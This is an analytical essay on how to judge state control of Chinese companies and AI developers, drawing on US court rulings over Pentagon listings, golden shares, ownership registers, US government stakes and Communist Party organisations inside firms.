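Hesai, a Shanghai company with shares on the Nasdaq exchange, makes lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars map their surroundings. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Friedman, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, upheld the Defense Department's listing of Hesai two months before upholding DJI's. Hesai had built or planned sites in two industrial zones whose official documents promote military-civil fusion. The company objected that Volvo, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business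 were in the zones too. Friedman answered that the statute requires only that a company reside in such a zone. That reading of the law is correct, but residence reveals little about whether a government controls a company.

Friedman was stricter about what counts as a contribution. The Pentagon argued that making any product with both civilian and military uses was enough, while Hesai argued that only suppliers to the military should count. Friedman required products with "substantial military application", whether or not the Chinese military uses them. The Pentagon's main evidence that lidar met this test was one article on the website Defense One, which the Pentagon had mistakenly left out of its original file. The evidence also included two government research projects on lidar, both of which had ended by 2021. Many AI models would probably pass the same test, including models from companies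 that have never dealt with a military.

On 18 August 2026 the appeals court reversed the decision without reviewing any of this evidence. Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process by making the listing final without first showing the company the unclassified evidence and letting it reply. The Pentagon warned that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to Beijing, but it did not explain how Hesai, which was already on the list, would do so. Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

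DJI had also made a due process claim and lost it four days earlier. It had argued that the listing almost entirely excluded it from its trade, which was hard to believe because DJI led the market. Hesai argued that the listing automatically barred it from government contracts. The same bar applied to DJI, but its lawyers had not pressed the point on appeal. The different results are therefore not evidence of which company is closer to the Chinese state.

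The Hesai ruling could make later cases more informative. If companies can respond to the evidence before the Pentagon decides, their responses will be in the file, and judges will no longer have to ignore a sworn statement like the one about Chengtong.

### WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies. Its founder, an American citizen, is the controlling shareholder. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026 on three grounds. On 7 August, Judge Boasberg's court suspended the listing because it found that all three grounds probably rested on misreadings.

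The Pentagon's main ground was that SASAC indirectly owned part of WuXi through a fund run by a state aircraft maker. The Pentagon said the fund held 5.32% of WuXi, but according to the sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that 5.32% of the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company. Boasberg did not need to adopt these figures, which came from outside the Pentagon's file, because the error was plain without them.

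The Pentagon also alleged that WuXi was affiliated with the agency that oversees China's defence science. It said that WuXi had received government approval for drug studies in partnership with five universities under that agency. But the approvals had gone to other applicants, mostly multinational drug companies, and the document listed WuXi only as a "third-party laboratory". The University of Michigan was the applicant for one study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

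The remaining ground, affiliation with the Chinese military, was based on one study at a military hospital. Novo Nordisk, a European drug company, had applied for the study, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of its three outside laboratories.

The ruling is preliminary, and the Pentagon may list WuXi again if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why it satisfies the law. Boasberg did not decide whether a laboratory's work on such studies could ever amount to affiliation. But he compared the Pentagon's claims with the documents it cited, so this ruling is the most useful one for judging the quality of the evidence. The case also shows how much business a mistaken listing can cost a company. WuXi earns about 70% of its revenue from American customers, and some of them cancelled or moved projects within weeks.

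Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models, filed its own suit in June 2026. Alibaba has a strong argument under the Hesai ruling if the Pentagon listed it without first showing it the unclassified evidence. Winning on that argument would provide no evidence of how much influence the Chinese state has over Qwen.

### TikTok v. Garland

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The US government feared that Beijing could make ByteDance hand over data on some 170 million American users. Chinese law requires companies to assist with intelligence work, and the Chinese state has a golden share in a ByteDance subsidiary.

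TikTok replied that China was unlikely to spy in this way because it had better methods. The Court upheld the law. It gave substantial respect to the government's prediction and accepted a reasonable inference about what China might do, without requiring evidence that China had already used ByteDance to obtain the data.

The ruling concerns what the Chinese state could make a company do, and it permits a precaution against that. Friedman, by contrast, was reviewing a claim that DJI already had a state owner, which a prediction could not establish. The duty to assist intelligence agencies applies to companies throughout China, so it is little evidence that the state directs any particular one (its likelihood ratio is near 1).

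| Company | Evidence offered | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Chief executive's state award; plans to invest in 5G and AI | Rejected, 2021 | Did not show effective control |
| DJI | State investor's stake of unknown size | Rejected, 2025 | Ownership requires some control |
| DJI | Employee's ministry project; one safety standard | Rejected, 2025 | Too little for a close relationship |
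| DJI | Plan for a research centre in Xi'an | Rejected, 2025 | No evidence that DJI built it |
| DJI | National Enterprise Technology Center title | Accepted, 2025 and 2026 | Reasonable to infer that DJI received the benefits |
| DJI | Military uses of its drones | Accepted, 2025; reversed, 2026 | Pentagon had blacked out its own reasons |
| Hesai | Sites in two military-civil fusion zones | Accepted, 2025; not reviewed on appeal | Statute requires only residence |
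| Hesai | Article on lidar; two state research projects | Accepted, 2025; not reviewed on appeal | Lidar has substantial military uses |
| WuXi AppTec | Supposed 5.32% state stake | Probably unlawful, 2026 | Pentagon misread a fund's portfolio |
| WuXi AppTec | Studies at university and military hospitals | Probably unlawful, 2026 | WuXi was only an outside laboratory |
| TikTok | Chinese intelligence law; data on American users | Accepted, 2025 | Reasonable prediction of what China might do |

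### How much a ruling tells outsiders

Because substantial evidence is a low standard, courts could uphold the listings of many independent companies, which can also have a research title or an office in a zone that counts toward a listing. Suppose, for illustration, that judges uphold 90% of the listings of state-controlled companies and 75% of the listings of independent ones. A ruling that upholds a listing then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises a 20% chance of state control to only 23%. A ruling against the Pentagon has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers the same 20% chance to about 9%.

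Those figures count all government defeats equally, though some are more informative than others. Hesai won on procedural grounds, so its case should hardly change anyone's estimate. WuXi's case should change it more, because the judge found that most of the alleged ties did not exist. The government has also relied on thin evidence against an American AI developer. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge called the government's record "slim".

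Classified evidence makes the rulings harder to interpret. Since the 2024 amendments, the law has expressly allowed the Pentagon to give such evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. If Friedman reads the classified pages on DJI and upholds the finding of contribution, outsiders will learn only that the classified evidence met a low standard. They can't assume that it is strong, given the mistakes in the public part of the case. In WuXi's case the Pentagon did not claim to have any classified intelligence, so its public reasons, which contained errors, were its whole case. In *TikTok v. Garland* the Supreme Court declined to consider the classified evidence, and the grounds for its decision are public.

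The court results are also a poor measure of the list's overall accuracy. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* reports that a growing number of companies are challenging their listings, but they are still a small share of the 188 on the list. Companies with the best arguments have the most reason to sue. A company with extensive state ties may avoid suing because the Pentagon would have to describe those ties in court.

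The facts in a court opinion are often more useful than the outcome to someone investigating a particular company. The court did not count DJI's office in Xi'an, but DJI admitted having it, so the office is better established than the state shareholding that the judge accepted.

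## Ownership records, golden shares and voting rights

Even if the Pentagon had known the exact size of the state's stakes in DJI and WuXi, it could not have told from the percentages alone whether the state controlled either company. A company can grant votes, claims on profits and special rights such as vetoes separately, so a government may be entitled to a fifth of the profits but have no say in the company's decisions, or be able to veto decisions without any right to profits.

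### How a golden share works in China

A golden share is a small state shareholding with special rights. British governments of the 1980s kept such shares in companies they privatised, and a Russian state bank later held one in the search company Yandex. China officially calls them "special management shares". Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by a firm that sells corporate ownership data, traces the Chinese version to guidance from Xi Jinping in 2013. The plan was for a state fund to take a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary, so that the company could grow with private and foreign money while the government kept some influence over it.

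In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald. The following year the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered every online news provider to adopt the system. The 2016 advice is good evidence of what state investors wanted, but the terms they obtained differ from company to company and are often unknown.

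The best-documented case is ByteDance, because the Financial Times saw the charter and bylaws of its main Chinese unit, then called Beijing ByteDance Technology. In April 2021 a fund connected to the CAC and two other state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of the unit. The price valued the unit at only 200 million yuan, which suggests that the investors wanted the rights attached to the shares, not a financial return. They could nominate one of the unit's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

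The charter gives Wu a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters. But the bylaws require Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who is in effect the chief censor. Wu can also chair the unit's content safety committee or choose who does.

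Much less is known about Alibaba. Chinese business records show that a CAC fund acquired 1% of a subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, in January 2023, and that the subsidiary then gained a new director called Zhou Mo. He or she is probably the mid-level CAC official of the same name. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser. Sayari gives the same account but cites the Financial Times, so it is not a second source.

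| | ByteDance unit | Alibaba unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% state stake | Documented | Documented |
| Director from the CAC | Documented | New director documented; link to the CAC rests on a matching name |
| Veto over the chief censor | Documented in the bylaws | Unknown |
| Purpose of controlling content | Follows from the bylaws | Reported by two unnamed people |

A 1% stake does not by itself prove that the state has a veto. In 2022, Beijing's municipal broadcaster took 1% of the main unit of Kuaishou, a video company, but Kuaishou said the broadcaster could not veto its business decisions. Companies also had some influence over who their state shareholder would be. In early 2023, people close to Tencent and the streaming service Bilibili said the companies were pushing for investors from their home cities, Shenzhen and Shanghai. Tencent presumably expected a local shareholder to be easier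 to deal with than the CAC's fund in Beijing.

### Whether the rights reach AI research

Wu's veto covers who runs censorship on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. None of the clauses that the Financial Times described mentions AI research. His say over strategy and investment plans is broad enough to cover a new data centre or a large training run, but only if the Beijing unit makes that decision. Even then, the other directors may be able to outvote him.

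It therefore matters which legal entity employs the researchers and owns the models. ByteDance said the Beijing unit holds the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao and has no "ownership, visibility or input" in the company's global operations. ByteDance has an obvious interest in saying so, and it did not say in that statement which entity its AI work inside China belongs to.

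Political arguments about golden shares can easily overlook which company the state has a stake in. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, TikTok's chief executive denied that the Chinese Communist Party controlled the app. Representative Dan Crenshaw replied that the Chinese government held golden shares in ByteDance, according to The Wire China. The state's 1% stake was in a Chinese subsidiary, not in the parent company that owns TikTok.

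Sayari cites media reports that the government bought the stake to secure control of TikTok's algorithm, after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of the app. Control of the algorithm would come closer to AI research, since a recommendation algorithm is a machine-learning system. But this is a claim about motive, and the reported clauses give the government no right over the algorithm.

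A chatbot's answers are content, but they also depend on research. An official with Wu's powers could therefore demand changes to how a developer filters the answers or trains the model to refuse questions about politics. Those powers would give the official little say over how much computing power the developer uses or whether it releases a model that could help someone build a weapon. When Sayari wrote, the state had used golden shares mainly in media and content companies, but Sayari warned that it could extend them to other industries.

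### Following a stake back to its owners

A share register lists a company's direct shareholders, and many of these are partnerships that invest other people's money. To find look-through ownership, an analyst follows each shareholder back to its final owners and multiplies the percentages along the way. If a state fund has 40% of a partnership and the partnership has 10% of a company, the fund's economic interest in the company is

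0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4%.

The fund's share of the votes may not be 4%, because the managing partner of an investment partnership normally votes all the shares, and the partners who put up most of the money have no say. The state fund votes the full 10% if it is the manager, and has no vote in the company if a private firm is the manager.

A look-through figure can also understate the state's control. Suppose a ministry owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of an AI developer. The ministry's look-through interest is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, yet it controls a majority of the shares at every level and can decide who runs the developer.

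WireScreen made these calculations for five Chinese developers in August 2026. The figures are for each developer's Chinese operating company, except MiniMax's, which are for the whole listed group.

| Developer | Founders' position | State interest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
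| StepFun | Register out of date | Shanghai state funds and others; size unknown |
| MiniMax | 72.1% of the votes when it listed in January | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. The 18.1% government stake appears only when the investment funds that hold its shares are traced back to their own investors. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, SASAC 1.3% and the city of Yangzhou 1%, and the smallest interests are 0.1%. WireScreen recorded another 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for government guidance funds. It did not add these to the total, presumably because the same money can appear in more than one category.

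Moonshot shows how misleading a register of direct shareholders can be, but an 18.1% state stake is weak evidence that the state controls the company. The founder has a majority. The eighteen state bodies answer to different levels of government and would have to coordinate through the managers of several funds to act together. The largest is a pension fund, which has an ordinary reason to want a return. State money is also common in Chinese venture capital, so a successful start-up is likely to have some whether or not a government directs it.

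The state's stake in Zhipu is less than half its stake in Moonshot, even with Tsinghua included. But Zhipu's origins tie it more closely to a public institution, since its founders came from Tsinghua's computer science department. Zhipu's figures are also more reliable, because it published them in the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing, whereas WireScreen had to reconstruct Moonshot's.

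### What the registers leave out

Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where foreign venture funds invest and the founders may hold shares. The parent files nothing in China, so Moonshot's 18.1% is a share of its Beijing company. The state's share of the whole group may be very different. Press reports put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot between the mid-teens and 36%, and Moonshot has never confirmed a figure.

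Registers can also be out of date. WireScreen's register for StepFun showed a controlling holding of 99%, but StepFun filed it before converting to a joint-stock company in April 2026. By then, several state investors had joined a funding round. DeepSeek's register changed so much between August and November that the August figures no longer describe the company.

The registers also don't show special rights. Sayari found no field in Chinese corporate records that identifies a golden share, so it looked for clues such as a holding of about 1%, a state owner further up the ownership chain and a new director with no known connection to the company. These clues can help an investigator find the right company, but the rights are set out in charters, bylaws and shareholder agreements, which private companies rarely publish. The register may also list the wrong owner if someone holds shares on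 another person's behalf under a private agreement.

### DeepSeek's first outside money

According to early talk, China's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead DeepSeek's June 2026 round, but reports said the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was in final talks to invest. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained in The Wire China that the AI fund's initial 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund, so both accounts could easily have referred to the same money.

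In the end neither fund led. DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, including the new money, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. The round would have covered 12.5% of the company, with about 5 percentage points going to Liang for his own 20 billion yuan and 7.5 to everyone else. The AI fund's 0.28% was worth about 1.1 billion yuan, a little over 2% of the money raised, which is consistent with a state fund taking part on a small scale.

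The commercial investors reportedly agreed not to sell for five years and accepted units without votes, which left the AI fund as the only outside investor with a vote. But the fund's 0.28% of the vote cannot defeat a founder who has nearly all the rest. The stake would matter more if the fund also had a board seat, a veto or access to internal records, but WireScreen reports none of these. The fund's unusual treatment does suggest that DeepSeek regarded the state as a different kind of investor from Tencent or the battery maker CATL, which also invested.

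Zhang thinks the state invests to bring DeepSeek's development into line with the domestic chip industry. That may well be its aim, but the stake is too small to enforce it.

The autumn fundraising brought in much more state money. If the state's reported 27% share of that round also applied within the partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, the state's economic interest through the partnership would be 0.27 × 0.173, or about 4.7%, nearly seventeen times the August figure. That percentage would not measure the state's voting power, because the partnership's manager may cast all of the partnership's votes.

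### American stakes

The US government acquired a golden share in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share lets the president appoint a director and veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants early. It gives no claim on profits. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after the commerce secretary reportedly warned that the president would use his veto. The reversal is strong evidence that the government had the capacity to control that decision and exercised it.

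Intel's case is nearly the reverse of US Steel's. In August 2025 the government converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises domestic chipmaking, into a 9.9% stake in Intel at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says this made the government Intel's largest shareholder. But the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Washington's formal rights suggest that it has more power over US Steel than over Intel, although ownership percentages alone would suggest that it has far more over Intel.

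The administration had announced about 30 such deals by the summer of 2026. In May it agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries is reportedly 1%, the same size as a typical Chinese golden share, but Deutscher mentions no board seat or veto.

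Talks about government stakes in AI laboratories began with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately proposing the idea to officials for months before it became a public issue, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that he was considering ways to make the public "a partner" in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax under which the largest AI companies would hand over 50% of their stock. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, though the conversations were "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

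Neither the government nor OpenAI had announced a deal by early December. Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, and its published steps concerned internal controls, outside audits and board committees. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes these steps as voluntary and reports no transfer of shares.

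OpenAI's proposal also shows that a company can influence a government. The proposal became public days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money by restricting its products, a conflict of interest that Zhang and Axios both point out. A state stake in an AI company could therefore be a sign that the company has won protection from its regulator rather than come under state control.

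### What fuller disclosure looks like

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe who can vote on what. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
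| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which give them an economic interest but almost no votes. The founders and the trust have most of the formal power through shares that pay nothing, so a look-through calculation based on economic interest would miss them both.

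The filing also covers less likely situations. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A government that had secretly bought most of the Class A shares would then win a vote it would normally lose to the founders. The founders also lose their 50.1% if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

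Even with disclosure this detailed, readers have to work out who would win a dispute. The trust elects most of the directors, but according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

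No government body appoints Anthropic's trustees, whereas state investors chose Wu Shugang under a contractual right. An analyst who only counted government connections might miss this important difference, because the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who belongs to a group that advises the government on national security.

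A government can have power over a company without owning shares, and the share classes do not show that power. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. The filing is therefore much better evidence that the government lacks votes in Anthropic than that it lacks influence over the company.

### When a stake is evidence of control

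A documented veto is direct proof of control over the matters it covers, so no likelihood ratio is needed to infer that control. ByteDance's bylaws prove that the state can block the choice of a chief censor at the Chinese unit, but not that Wu has ever done so. The US government has reportedly used its veto at US Steel, over a plant closure. Neither right would establish who directs a company's AI research.

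For matters outside its terms, such a right is only evidence of control, though perhaps fairly strong evidence. Suppose that 30% of state-controlled AI developers and 5% of comparable independent ones have given a state investor a veto over something important. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so finding a veto raises a 20% chance of control to 60%. A stake without votes or special rights is far less informative. If 75% of controlled developers and 50% of independent ones have a state investor with such a stake, the ratio is 1.5, and finding one raises the 20% to only about 27%. These frequencies are guesses, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, because a founder gives up much more by accepting a veto than by accepting a passive investor.

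A state's stake gives it control of a company when it carries enough votes to choose the board. A majority of the votes is enough. A smaller share can be enough if the other shareholders are scattered, but not if a founder holds a majority. In August 2026, none of the five Chinese developers was known to have a state stake large enough to choose the board, though the size of StepFun's had not been measured.

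The most useful missing document on DeepSeek is the agreement for the partnership through which China Mobile and China Telecom invested. If Liang manages the partnership and votes its shares, the state carriers have made only a financial investment, however large. But if the carriers can remove the manager or block decisions about chips, model releases or senior staff, the state has some control over DeepSeek's AI work, even with an economic interest below 5%.

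## Communist Party organisations inside private companies

The Chinese Communist Party can have an organisation inside a company without owning any of its shares. The organisation is made up of party members who work at the company, and it answers to a higher party committee, not to the shareholders. Its members study party documents, hold social events and recruit colleagues. In some companies they also have a say in business decisions, but outsiders can rarely tell which ones.

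### What the rules require

The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members. A workplace with more than 100 normally has a party committee, which may oversee several smaller cells. *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025), a report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, explains that state law supports the requirement for party organisations. Since 1993, the Company Law has required companies to provide the conditions these organisations need for their activities.

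A party organisation's formal role depends on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, it takes part in decisions on major issues. According to *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026), the Company Law has expressly given it that authority since 2024. In a private company, its duties under the party constitution are to carry out party policy, see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and promote the company's "healthy development". These duties do not give it a right to decide on investments or choose managers.

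The party constitution binds party members, not companies. But Chinese law makes a company's charter binding on its directors and managers, so a company that writes a role for a party organisation into its charter makes that role legally enforceable.

### How common they are

Published figures for the share of private companies with a party organisation range from about 7% to 100%, mainly because they cover different groups of companies. The party's personnel department reported a share of 73% in 2017. The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, an official business association, put it at 48% in 2018. The China scholar Jerome Doyon suggests in Asia Times that the 73% figure may include firms that share a joint branch with others. The figure of about 7%, which covers private firms of every size, comes from *Has the Communist Party of China (CPC) increased its control over private corporations?*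 (Hawes, 2022).

Large companies are the relevant group for judging AI developers, and over 92% of China's 500 largest private companies have a party organisation. Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, searched company websites and news reports for the 100 leading internet firms of 2020. Of the 89 that were not state-owned, 76 had a party organisation, as did every firm in the top 30. Ma found no information on the remaining 13, which may still have had one.

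The presence of a party organisation alone is therefore almost no evidence that the state controls a company. Even if every state-controlled company among the 500 has a party organisation, finding one in a company raises the chance of state control from 20% to only about 22%.

It is also unclear whether the party's presence has grown. Hawes argues that it has not, because the number of private firms with a party branch fell by about 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019. But Almén and Carlsson report that the number of party organisations in companies of all kinds fell by the same amount, from 1.87 million to 1.47 million, so Hawes's figure probably includes state-owned companies. Almén and Carlsson know of no private companies that disbanded their party organisations, and the total had risen to 1.6 million by 2023. Von Carnap (2025) makes a similar mistake in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*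 by attributing all 1.6 million organisations to private companies.

### Party clauses in company charters

In 2015 the party told state-owned companies to give it a formal place in their charters, and SASAC, the state's shareholding agency, later circulated model clauses. The policy did not apply to private companies. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for amendments made from 2015 to 2018. They then recorded which of ten model clauses each company had adopted. Their percentages imply these counts:

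| Clause | 1,006 state-owned companies | 2,440 private companies | How many times more common in state-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any party clause | 901 (90%) | 145 (5.9%) | 15 |
| Board consults the party committee before major decisions | 670 (67%) | 53 (2.2%) | 31 |
| Managers consult the party committee before major decisions | 373 (37%) | 20 (0.8%) | 45 |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 309 (31%) | 7 (0.3%) | 107 |

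Almost every company that amended its charter promised to follow the party's constitution. Milhaupt and Lin told the US securities regulator in their letter *Response to Request for Comments* (2021) that this promise reveals very little about how much control the party has. They considered the consultation clauses much more informative because those clauses change how a company makes decisions.

The ratios in the table compare state-owned companies, which were instructed to adopt the clauses, with private companies, which were not, so they are not likelihood ratios for state control of private companies. If, for illustration, 10% of state-controlled private companies and 2% of similar independent ones had a board consultation clause, the likelihood ratio would be 5. Finding the clause would then raise the probability of state control from 20% to 56%.

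Private companies with political connections were more likely to amend their charters. Among companies that made amendments, 64% had a director or chief executive who had held a mid-level or higher government or party post, compared with 47% of companies that made none. But connections had only a weak effect on which clauses a company chose. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that many private companies were mainly signalling loyalty. Volunteering a harmless clause shows that a company wants officials' favour, but doesn't show that it takes their orders.

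A party clause also becomes a less useful signal as more private companies adopt one. By 2022 about half of listed private companies had one, and roughly four-fifths of those used only the standard wording from the Company Law. Even if every state-owned company had a clause by then, the ratio for "any party clause" would have fallen from 15 to about 2. Clauses that went beyond the standard wording were still uncommon, and only around 9% of listed private companies had one.

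### Whether party organisations change what companies do

Hawes argues that a private company's owners usually control its party branch. Management appoints and pays the branch's officers. In a 2010 survey, almost 70% of entrepreneurs who belonged to the party were also party secretaries of their own companies. In about 15% of private firms, the branch held no regular meetings. Huawei's branch is active, but Hawes describes it as a training centre that motivates staff to work harder for the company.

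Ma sees similar facts as a sign of the party's reach. According to an official report from 2021, all 722 internet companies that regulators considered important had party organisations, and in 76.7% of them a senior manager was the party secretary. Ma accepts that these organisations have no formal power over business decisions. But they can recommend party members for important jobs, and they keep local party bodies informed about content moderation, hiring and investment plans.

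A manager who is also party secretary could be passing the party's wishes to the company or protecting the company from the party. Asia Times suggests telling these apart by which manager holds the post. If the owner or chief executive is the secretary, the party organisation tends to share the company's priorities, and some owners give the top party posts to relatives. If another manager is the secretary, the post can strengthen their position within the company.

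Survey data provide better evidence that party organisations affect spending. *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance* used a 2006 national survey of private firms to compare those just above the three-member threshold with those just below it. These firms should otherwise be similar, so a jump in benefits at the threshold is probably due to the party organisation. The study found that party committees improved pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety.

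This design is more convincing than comparing firms with and without a party committee, since generous employers may also be more willing to have one. But owners can influence how many party members they employ, and a firm with three or four members in 2006 is a poor guide to a large technology company today. Better pensions show that the party organisation had influence, but not that it could overrule an owner about a research project.

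Almén and Carlsson describe a study by Zhang and Liu that comes closer to testing control. Listed private companies became less profitable after state investors acquired more than 5% of them, and the decline was larger where there had been no party branch before. Owners rarely want lower profits, so the decline could reflect outside control. But the state investor and the new party branch tended to come at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much of the decline the branch caused.

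The Swedish report also examines political signalling, meaning the laws, speeches and campaigns that tell companies in general what the party wants. It finds that signalling puts substantial pressure on private companies, whereas party organisations affect corporate governance only in some of them. A Chinese company can therefore follow the party's wishes without its party organisation doing anything. Managers of Swedish-owned companies in China told Almén and Carlsson that party activities had no effect on their business, but they had reasons to be discreet, and Chinese-owned companies may differ.

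Public praise for the party is weak evidence too. Mueller finds in *The Party and the Firm* that Chinese companies have increasingly adopted the party's language, especially in state-owned and strategic sectors. An AI developer that quotes Xi Jinping in its annual report may only be doing what its competitors do.

### Do private and state-owned companies really differ?

Milhaupt and Zheng's claim that large Chinese companies have similar relations with the state, whoever owns them, is still disputed. Lin and Milhaupt find some support for it in company charters. About a tenth of state-owned companies failed to adopt mandatory clauses, while some private companies adopted them voluntarily. Among companies that amended their charters, large private ones chose much the same clauses as state-owned ones. But so few private companies had amended theirs that this is weak evidence about large private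 companies in general. Lin and Milhaupt also concede that the adoption rates, 90% for state-owned companies and 6% for private ones, are not very different from the 100% and 0% expected if ownership alone determined adoption.

Critics of Milhaupt and Zheng point out that private companies operate under different laws and regulations from state-owned ones. Some entrepreneurs sit in local people's congresses, but none is a member of the party's Central Committee. Employees who are party members normally elect the party secretary in a private company, whereas higher party bodies choose the leaders of state-owned companies.

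Zeng (2024), in *Corporate Governance in China*, gives the critics some support. Zeng interviewed 41 company lawyers, law-firm lawyers and entrepreneurs in 2020 and 2021, and concluded that party organisations dominate major decisions in state-owned companies, while shareholders run private companies, though the party occasionally intervenes for political reasons.

Milhaupt and Zheng are mostly concerned with how much companies depend on official favour, while their critics are mostly concerned with who has formal authority. Both could be right about the same AI developer. Its party committee may have no part in ordinary decisions, but the company may still be unable to refuse a serious demand from the government.

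### Better evidence than presence

A party secretary who is also a senior executive is slightly better evidence of control than a party organisation alone. If 77 of 100 important internet companies have such a secretary, including all 20 that the state controls, learning that a company has one raises the probability that the state controls it from 20% to 26%. The probability would rise further if the secretary were not the company's owner and a higher party body had appointed them.

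A charter clause that requires the board to consult the party committee before major decisions is stronger evidence, because it gives the party a right to be heard. But it does not give the party a veto like the one attached to ByteDance's golden share, so the board can consult the committee and still do as it planned.

The best evidence would be minutes showing that the board agreed on a plan, then changed it to the company's detriment after the party committee objected. That would show the party controlling a particular decision. Companies seldom publish such minutes, so they are most likely to come out through a leak or a lawsuit.

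At least one large AI developer has had a manager who also held a party post. CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance* cites a 2018 article on a party website about Tencent, which now develops its own language models. A deputy secretary of Tencent's party organisation led the company's information security team, which also handled "public opinion guidance". This is good evidence that the party had a channel into content control, but much weaker evidence that it had one into Tencent's AI research, since the article does not show that the team ran that research.

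Alibaba has had a party branch since 2000 and Baidu since 2005, but this shows only that the party is present in these companies. Even the size of Alibaba's party organisation is uncertain, since von Carnap reports more than 7,000 party members in 2018 and Ma reports 3,300.

For newer developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, it would help to have a list of party officers and their jobs at the company, and the current charter of the Chinese company that employs the researchers. Zhipu's charter is easier to check because the company is listed in Hong Kong. If a developer has an offshore parent, the parent's charter may contain no party clause even if the Chinese subsidiary's does.

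## Dependence on government contracts, subsidies and computing power

A company may be unable to refuse a government that buys 40% of what it sells, even if it has no state shareholder and its party committee is inactive. Officials can take the contract away, although it gives them no right to run the company. Whether that amounts to control depends, as it did for General Motors, on how much the company would lose by refusing.

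### How dependence could turn into direction

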